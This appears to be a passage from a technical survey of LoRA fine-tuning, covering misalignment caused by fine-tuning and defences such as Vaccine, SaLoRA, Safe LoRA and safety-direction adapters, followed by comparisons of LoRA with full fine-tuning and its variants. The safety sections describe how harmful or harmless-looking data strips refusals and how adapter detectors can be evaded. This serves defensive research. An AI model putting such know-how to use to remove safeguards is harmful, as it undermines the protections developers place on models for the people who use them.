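Researchers have not agreed on why fine-tuning can make a model misaligned. Some think it strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains. Others point to the intentions implied by the training data, or to properties of the training process.

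Studies have also usually measured the effect crudely, often with fewer than fifty questions and one overall score. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, across eight open-weight models and 13 training sets. They also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall score differed widely in which behaviours had changed. A safety test that covers only one or two kinds of behaviour could therefore miss the change.

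### Defences before and during fine-tuning

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning.

Vaccine, a method from 2024, is applied before any harmful fine-tuning, during the developer's safety training. Harmful fine-tuning shifts the model's internal representations of its input, and refusals that depend on those representations can fail. Vaccine disturbs the representations while the model learns to refuse, so that the refusals still work after a later shift. Li and colleagues tested Vaccine against a different kind of attack, which plants hidden triggers by editing weights directly. In one test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, Vaccine cut the attack's success rate from 40% to about 10%, but the model's accuracy at sorting news stories fell from 32% to 13%. In other tests,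 Vaccine made the attack more successful.

Zhang and colleagues propose another change to safety training, replacing stock refusals with answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request. In three pairings of a model with a safety dataset, training on these answers held up better under later fine-tuning than the alternatives they tried. Even so, 59 to 70% of the models' answers to AdvBench were harmful afterwards.

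SaLoRA identifies the directions in a layer's output that matter most for safety and keeps the adapter's update orthogonal to them during fine-tuning. If the orthonormal columns of a matrix U are those directions, the layer uses (I − UUᵀ)BA in place of BA, where I is the identity matrix. The adapter can still learn the user's task, but it can't change the layer's output along those directions.

Li and colleagues tested SaLoRA on instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. When 5% of the 5,000 training examples were harmful, SaLoRA reduced attack success only from 96 to 84% on Llama and from 94 to 88% on Qwen. Any answer that was not a refusal counted as a successful attack. When all the training data was harmless, the refusal rate with SaLoRA was 99% on both models, but ordinary LoRA also reached 95% on Llama and 99% on Qwen, so there was little damage to prevent.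 They recommend SaLoRA against accidental safety loss but do not consider it sufficient against a deliberate attack.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Safe LoRA corrects a finished adapter, without any training or data. It needs two versions of the model: the base version, which has learned only to predict text, and the chat version, which has had safety training. For each layer, it calculates

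V = W_chat − W_base

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. V records what chat and safety training changed in the layer. Multiplying the adapter's update ΔW = BA by C gives most weight to the directions that this training changed most. Safe LoRA then compares CΔW with ΔW by their cosine similarity, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold τ, it replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it leaves the layer alone. Because CBA = (CB)A, the corrected adapter has the same shape as before and fits in a file of the same size.

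SaLoRA keeps the adapter away from directions that matter for safety. Safe LoRA takes nearly the opposite approach, assuming that an update is safer when it stays close to the directions in which safety training moved the weights.

Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on an adapter for summarizing conversations whose training data also contained 100 harmful examples. Correcting only about 11% of the adapted layers lowered the average harmfulness score from 2.63 to 1.30 and the summary quality score from 50.7% to 49.8%. Llama 3 needed corrections to about 35% of its layers. When Llama 2-Chat was trained on harmful examples alone, correcting every layer restored its original safety, but that adapter had learned nothing useful to preserve.

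Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on science questions, the most accurate version with ordinary LoRA scored 74%, and the most accurate with Safe LoRA scored 70%. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, Safe LoRA reduced accuracy on the same task and also made the model less safe. Hsu and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how Safe LoRA works may be able to get around it.

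The Safety Direction Adapter, which Han and Takahashi (2026) introduced in November 2026 in *Safety Direction Adapter*, leaves the fine-tuned weights alone and adds a small adapter of its own. Han and Takahashi run harmful and harmless prompts through the original chat model and average its internal activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a safety direction v. The adapter then adds

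ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

to each chosen weight matrix W. The term vᵀW measures how strongly the layer writes along v, so the update makes the layer's output along v stronger by a factor of 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. In the main tests on small models λ was 0.2, which strengthens it by 20%. The update has rank 1, so PEFT can load and remove it like any other LoRA adapter. One such adapter can serve every fine-tuned model that descends from the same chat model.

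Han and Takahashi tested it on eight variants of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, most of which other developers had fine-tuned and published. The models' average safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3 out of 100, compared with 55.8 for Meta's original chat model. General ability stayed the same, but the models refused slightly more harmless requests. The side effects were larger on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen, where safety improved by 5.6 points but the score for accepting harmless requests fell by 7.6 points and general ability fell by 2.5. The scores are also uncertain, because the three AI judges all agreed on only 22% of the answers. Han and Takahashi did not test attacks designed to defeat the adapter, and they warn that others could use a published safety direction to weaken refusals.

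### Who can impose a defence

When a company fine-tunes a model for a customer, the customer sends data and gets access to the resulting model, but never holds the weights. The company can reject harmful data, train with SaLoRA, correct the adapter with Safe LoRA, test the result and refuse to serve it, and the customer can't skip any of these steps.

Li and colleagues reproduced an attack that uses only harmless-looking questions and answers, and it cut the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 74% to 6%. Screening for harmful text would probably miss such data, so a company also has to test the trained model.

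A site that hosts adapters could inspect uploaded files without running the models. Paul (2026) tested this approach in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, a small study with 38 adapters. A classifier using only the weights perfectly separated normal adapters from those trained with DPO towards worse answers. It failed completely on adapters that Paul had built by another method, rating all of them healthier than every DPO adapter. An uploader could therefore avoid such a detector by changing the method.

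The publisher of an open-weight model cannot control what users do with it after release. Anyone with the weights can train with ordinary LoRA instead of SaLoRA, leave out the Safe LoRA correction, or detach a safety adapter. These tools therefore help users who want to keep the model safe, but the publisher can rely only on safeguards built into the weights before release to stop users who want to remove its safety training.

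Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's weights hard to misuse. The developer simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that such fine-tuning works poorly. Lermen and colleagues discuss an early version called self-destructing models, which Henderson and colleagues introduced in 2023. They note that the method takes a lot of computation and that it was unclear whether it would work on a general language model. They suggest a more modest goal of guaranteeing that a model withstands LoRA up to a certain rank. An attacker could still use a higher rank or full fine-tuning, but might have to pay more.

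Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which leaves the model with less harmful knowledge for an attacker to uncover. The attacker then has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which is harder than training away its refusals. Lermen and colleagues thought filtering might help somewhat but saw a limit, because some knowledge has both good and bad uses. For example, developers who want a model to help programmers find and fix security flaws can't filter out everything that would help someone exploit those flaws.

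## LoRA measured against full fine-tuning and newer methods, from 2024

In early tests, LoRA and QLoRA scored about as well as full fine-tuning. Most of those tests used narrow tasks or small models, so researchers did not know whether LoRA would match full fine-tuning on harder tasks, or whether it changed a model in the same way.

### Learning less and forgetting less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on code and on mathematics. For each subject they used both raw text (up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of web pages about mathematics) and questions with answers (73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics). They used PEFT to attach adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 to every weight matrix in the model's blocks, and they searched for the best learning rate for each method.

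The table gives the best scores on HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | HumanEval | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Raw mathematics | GSM8K | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code questions and answers | HumanEval | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | GSM8K | 64.2% | 63.4% |

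On raw text, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with more data. After 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 adapter only matched full fine-tuning after 4 billion. On questions and answers about code, rank 256 caught up, but the lower ranks that most people use did not. After four passes through the data, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%. When Biderman and colleagues trained on Tülu 2, a general mixture of instructions and conversations that is closer to ordinary alignment training, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning.

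LoRA also forgot less. The researchers measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on raw code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the rank-256 LoRA model scored 61.7%. After training on raw mathematics, the two were almost equal, at 61.3% and 61.6%.

To see why LoRA learned less, Biderman and colleagues examined the weight changes from full fine-tuning. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces ordered from strongest to weakest. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. Even after only 0.25 billion tokens, the number of pieces needed to account for 90% of the variation in a matrix of changes was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank.

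This result counts against the hypothesis by Hu and colleagues that the change a task requires has a low rank, but doesn't refute it. A low-rank change that works equally well might exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it. The measurement also covered only training on raw code.

### Intruder dimensions

Two models with the same score can still have quite different weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors (the directions in the decomposition) of weight matrices before and after training. They define an intruder dimension as a singular vector y of the trained matrix that resembles none of the original singular vectors xᵢ:

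maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where ε is a chosen threshold. Among the ten strongest directions in each matrix, full fine-tuning produced almost no intruder dimensions. LoRA produced them in Llama 2 at ranks up to at least 256, though a rank-2048 adapter for mathematics had none.

Models with more intruder dimensions had usually forgotten more. To test whether the intruder dimensions caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the strongest one in each matrix after training:

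W′ = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here ΔW is the adapter's update, σ is the intruder's singular value, and u and v are its output and input directions. The intruder is unchanged at λ = 1 and removed at λ = 0. For a rank-256 mathematics adapter on Llama 2, λ = 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength instead increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting and contribute little to the task.

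LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy. It forgot more when the learning rate was too high, and when the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small text model from 2019, on six tasks in a row. They merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next, and intruder dimensions accumulated. A developer who merges an SFT adapter and then trains a DPO adapter on top does something similar, but with only two stages and usually a far larger model, so the model may forget much less.

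*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) confirms that a model fine-tuned with plain LoRA can forget a good deal. A penalty on changes that would harm the model's earlier abilities recovered about 4 percentage points, but strengthening it made the model learn less of the new task.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

The most favourable results for LoRA came from *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and measured how well each model predicted the text (its loss). High-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then slowed down, sooner at lower ranks.

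LoRA needed adapters on all layers to match full fine-tuning, especially on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse at rank 256 than adapters on the feed-forward layers at rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters. Across 14 models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so reusing the rate from a full fine-tuning recipe will make LoRA look worse than it is. Schulman and colleagues have no adequate theory for this ratio.

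For reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a rank-1 adapter was enough. The explanation is that this training provides little information. In supervised training, every token of the example answer provides information. In the type of reinforcement learning used here, the model writes a whole answer and receives one score, which provides about one bit if the answer is marked only right or wrong. In one experiment, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits.

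Thinking Machines also found that an adapter too small for its dataset learns less efficiently. In some experiments, large batches hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and raising the rank did not fix this. However, both methods worked best with small batches, so users can often avoid the problem by keeping batches small.

LoRA needs about two-thirds as much arithmetic per training step as full fine-tuning. For an N by N weight matrix, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the error back and N² to compute the weight gradients. LoRA replaces the last N² with the much smaller number needed to train A and B. Even so, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to run slower than full fine-tuning in standard software.

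Hugging Face repeated the reinforcement-learning result in TRL. In its *LoRA Without Regret* guide, a rank-1 adapter on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 reached about the same reward as full fine-tuning over 500 steps and used much less memory. The guide recommends rank 256 for SFT, ranks 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning, and batches smaller than 32. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA also matched full fine-tuning on small datasets, again with a learning rate about ten times higher.

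### How small an adapter can be

A rank-1 adapter can still be far larger than reinforcement learning requires. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to solve GSM8K problems with a method they named TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the strongest pieces of the original matrix W, and the matrices P are random. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which every layer can share. With 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 it reached 95%. Supervised training with 13 numbers reached only 83%. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for the same model has about 2.5 million parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026).

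Thirteen parameters can't hold much new mathematics, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and learned a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format, since the untrained model scored 88% on the same problems in another evaluation. Qwen may also have seen similar problems before, and Llama models responded much less to such small updates. *Bits That Count* supports the general idea that a few bits of information can be enough to bring out an ability a model already has, as opposed to teaching it a new one. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't show that 13 parameters would be enough to teach a model when to refuse.

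For supervised training, a method for choosing the rank came in November 2026 with Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026). Engram, a company that trains models for individual users, first measures how many bits the dataset contains from the base model's point of view:

bits = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how unlikely the next token was under the model, so text that the model already predicts well adds few bits. A typical dataset has about one bit per token, so 10 million tokens contain about 1.25 MB. Engram then trains adapters on artificial datasets with a known number of bits to measure how much each rank can store. The right rank for a real dataset is the smallest one that can store all of its bits. Engram reports that these predictions hold on real datasets, and that larger adapters store less per parameter.

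The rule gives the rank needed to memorize a dataset. A model that only has to learn a general behaviour from the examples may need a lower rank.

### How far the results agree

Adapter capacity explains much of the disagreement between Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix in Llama 2's blocks has about 640 million parameters. It could store about 1.3 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, an estimate that Thinking Machines cites for neural networks in general. Twenty billion tokens of raw code contain roughly 20 billion bits, so LoRA should fall behind full fine-tuning.

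The same calculation does not explain the results on questions and answers about code. A rank-64 adapter could store about 320 million bits, over four times the roughly 73 million in the dataset, yet it scored well below full fine-tuning. Engram's finding about larger adapters explains part of this discrepancy, though perhaps not all of it. The two studies also measured different things. Thinking Machines mostly compared prediction loss in supervised training, while Biderman and colleagues counted working programs. A small difference in loss might mean a larger difference in the number of working programs.

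None of the work on capacity addresses forgetting. A LoRA model can match full fine-tuning on its task and still have intruder dimensions, so a developer has to separately test the abilities and safety behaviour that training was not meant to change.

### More than forty methods

While some researchers compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, others proposed replacements for LoRA. PEFT had four methods at launch and more than 40 by June 2026. The table describes LoRA and six alternatives and shows how many parameters each one trains for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, at rank 8 for methods that have a rank.

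| Method | What it changes | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Adds (α/r)BA to the weights | 65,536 |
| Rank-stabilized LoRA | Divides α by √r instead of r | 65,536 |
| LoRA-FA | Leaves A at its random starting values and trains only B | 32,768 |
| DoRA | Uses LoRA to change the direction of each column of weights, and trains the column's length separately | 69,632 |
| VeRA | Shares one fixed random A and B among all layers, and trains two vectors that rescale them in each layer | 4,104 |
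| IA3 | Multiplies each of a layer's outputs by a trained number | 4,096 |
| OFT | Rotates the weights with an orthogonal matrix, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them | 63,488, with blocks of 32 |

The original LoRA formula multiplies BA by α/r. If α stays fixed, going from rank 16 to rank 256 divides this multiplier by 16, which can cancel much of the benefit of a larger adapter. Rank-stabilized LoRA divides α by √r instead, so the same change reduces the multiplier only fourfold. Biderman and colleagues dealt with the same problem by setting α to twice the rank.

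LoRA-FA saves more memory than you would expect from the number of trained parameters, because it freezes A and trains only B. Computing the gradient for A requires storing each layer's full input, but the gradient for B needs only Ax, which at rank 8 is eight numbers per token.

### The 2026 benchmark and the learning rate

Few people use the alternatives to LoRA. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (June 2026) reports that LoRA was the method in 98.4% of the 20,834 model descriptions on the company's site that mentioned exactly one parameter-efficient fine-tuning method. The library's developers thought this might partly reflect LoRA's early start and its many tutorials, so they tested the methods on the same models, data and hardware.

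The mathematics test measured the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on GSM8K after training. Plain LoRA scored 48.1% with 22.5 GB of memory, and rank-stabilized LoRA scored 53.2% with 22.6 GB. Lily, the most accurate method discussed, reached 54.9% but needed 25.6 GB. LoRA-FA needed only 20.2 GB. In the image test, a model had to learn to draw a particular toy cat. OFT scored 0.708 for similarity to real pictures of the toy and used 9.01 GB, while LoRA scored 0.697 and used 9.97 GB.

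Hugging Face concluded that LoRA is a good choice but should not be the default. The developers acknowledged that they could not tune every method's settings thoroughly. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) showed how much such tuning can matter. They found that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA variants had used a fixed learning rate. They then compared LoRA with nine variants, including DoRA, on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate for each method. The best scores were generally within one or two percentage points of each other.

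Their results for PiSSA show how comparing methods at a single learning rate can mislead. PiSSA, a LoRA variant, starts A and B from the strongest components of the original weights. On mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and batches of 64, PiSSA scored 13.7% and LoRA 9.1% at a learning rate of 0.00002. At 0.0011, LoRA scored 19.8% and PiSSA 15.5%. With the best rate for each, the two scores were nearly equal, at 20.7% and 20.5%. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) similarly reports that many variants beat plain LoRA at low learning rates, but that plain LoRA reaches a higher peak than most of them.

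The five-point lead of rank-stabilized LoRA in Hugging Face's benchmark may have the same cause. At rank r, rank-stabilized LoRA is plain LoRA with α multiplied by √r. Thinking Machines' analysis implies that, with the Adam optimizer, this has essentially the same effect as multiplying the learning rate for B by √r. Plain LoRA might therefore close much of the gap with a better learning rate. Rank-stabilized scaling is still a useful default for users who don't want to tune the learning rate.

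The memory savings from LoRA-FA and OFT are more reliable than the differences in accuracy, because tuning the learning rate does not change how much memory a method needs. Lee and colleagues did not test OFT, VeRA, IA3 or any image model, so their results do not contradict OFT's advantage on images, which is small and comes from a single task.

### Converting other adapters to LoRA

Other software often supports only LoRA. The serving engine vLLM, for example, can't load an OFT adapter. Hugging Face has therefore added functions to PEFT that convert some other kinds of adapter to LoRA. In general, a conversion can take the difference between the adapted and original weights, keep its r largest singular components, and discard the rest. This gives the closest possible approximation at rank r.

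Hugging Face tested the conversion on an image adapter made with GraLoRA, which divides each weight matrix into blocks with separate small adapters. The similarity score fell from 0.702 to 0.694. Plain LoRA scored 0.697 on the same benchmark, so GraLoRA lost its small lead after conversion, though Hugging Face calls the scores before and after virtually identical. It is therefore worth comparing a converted adapter with one trained as LoRA from the start.

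The newer methods are also less stable as software. Hugging Face rewrote OFT in PEFT version 0.16.0 to make it faster and use less memory, and adapters saved with earlier versions no longer worked. After another change in version 0.18.0, Hugging Face advised users to retrain their OFT adapters. Its documentation, which lists 0.20.0 as the latest stable version, still recommends LoRA as a starting point for new users.
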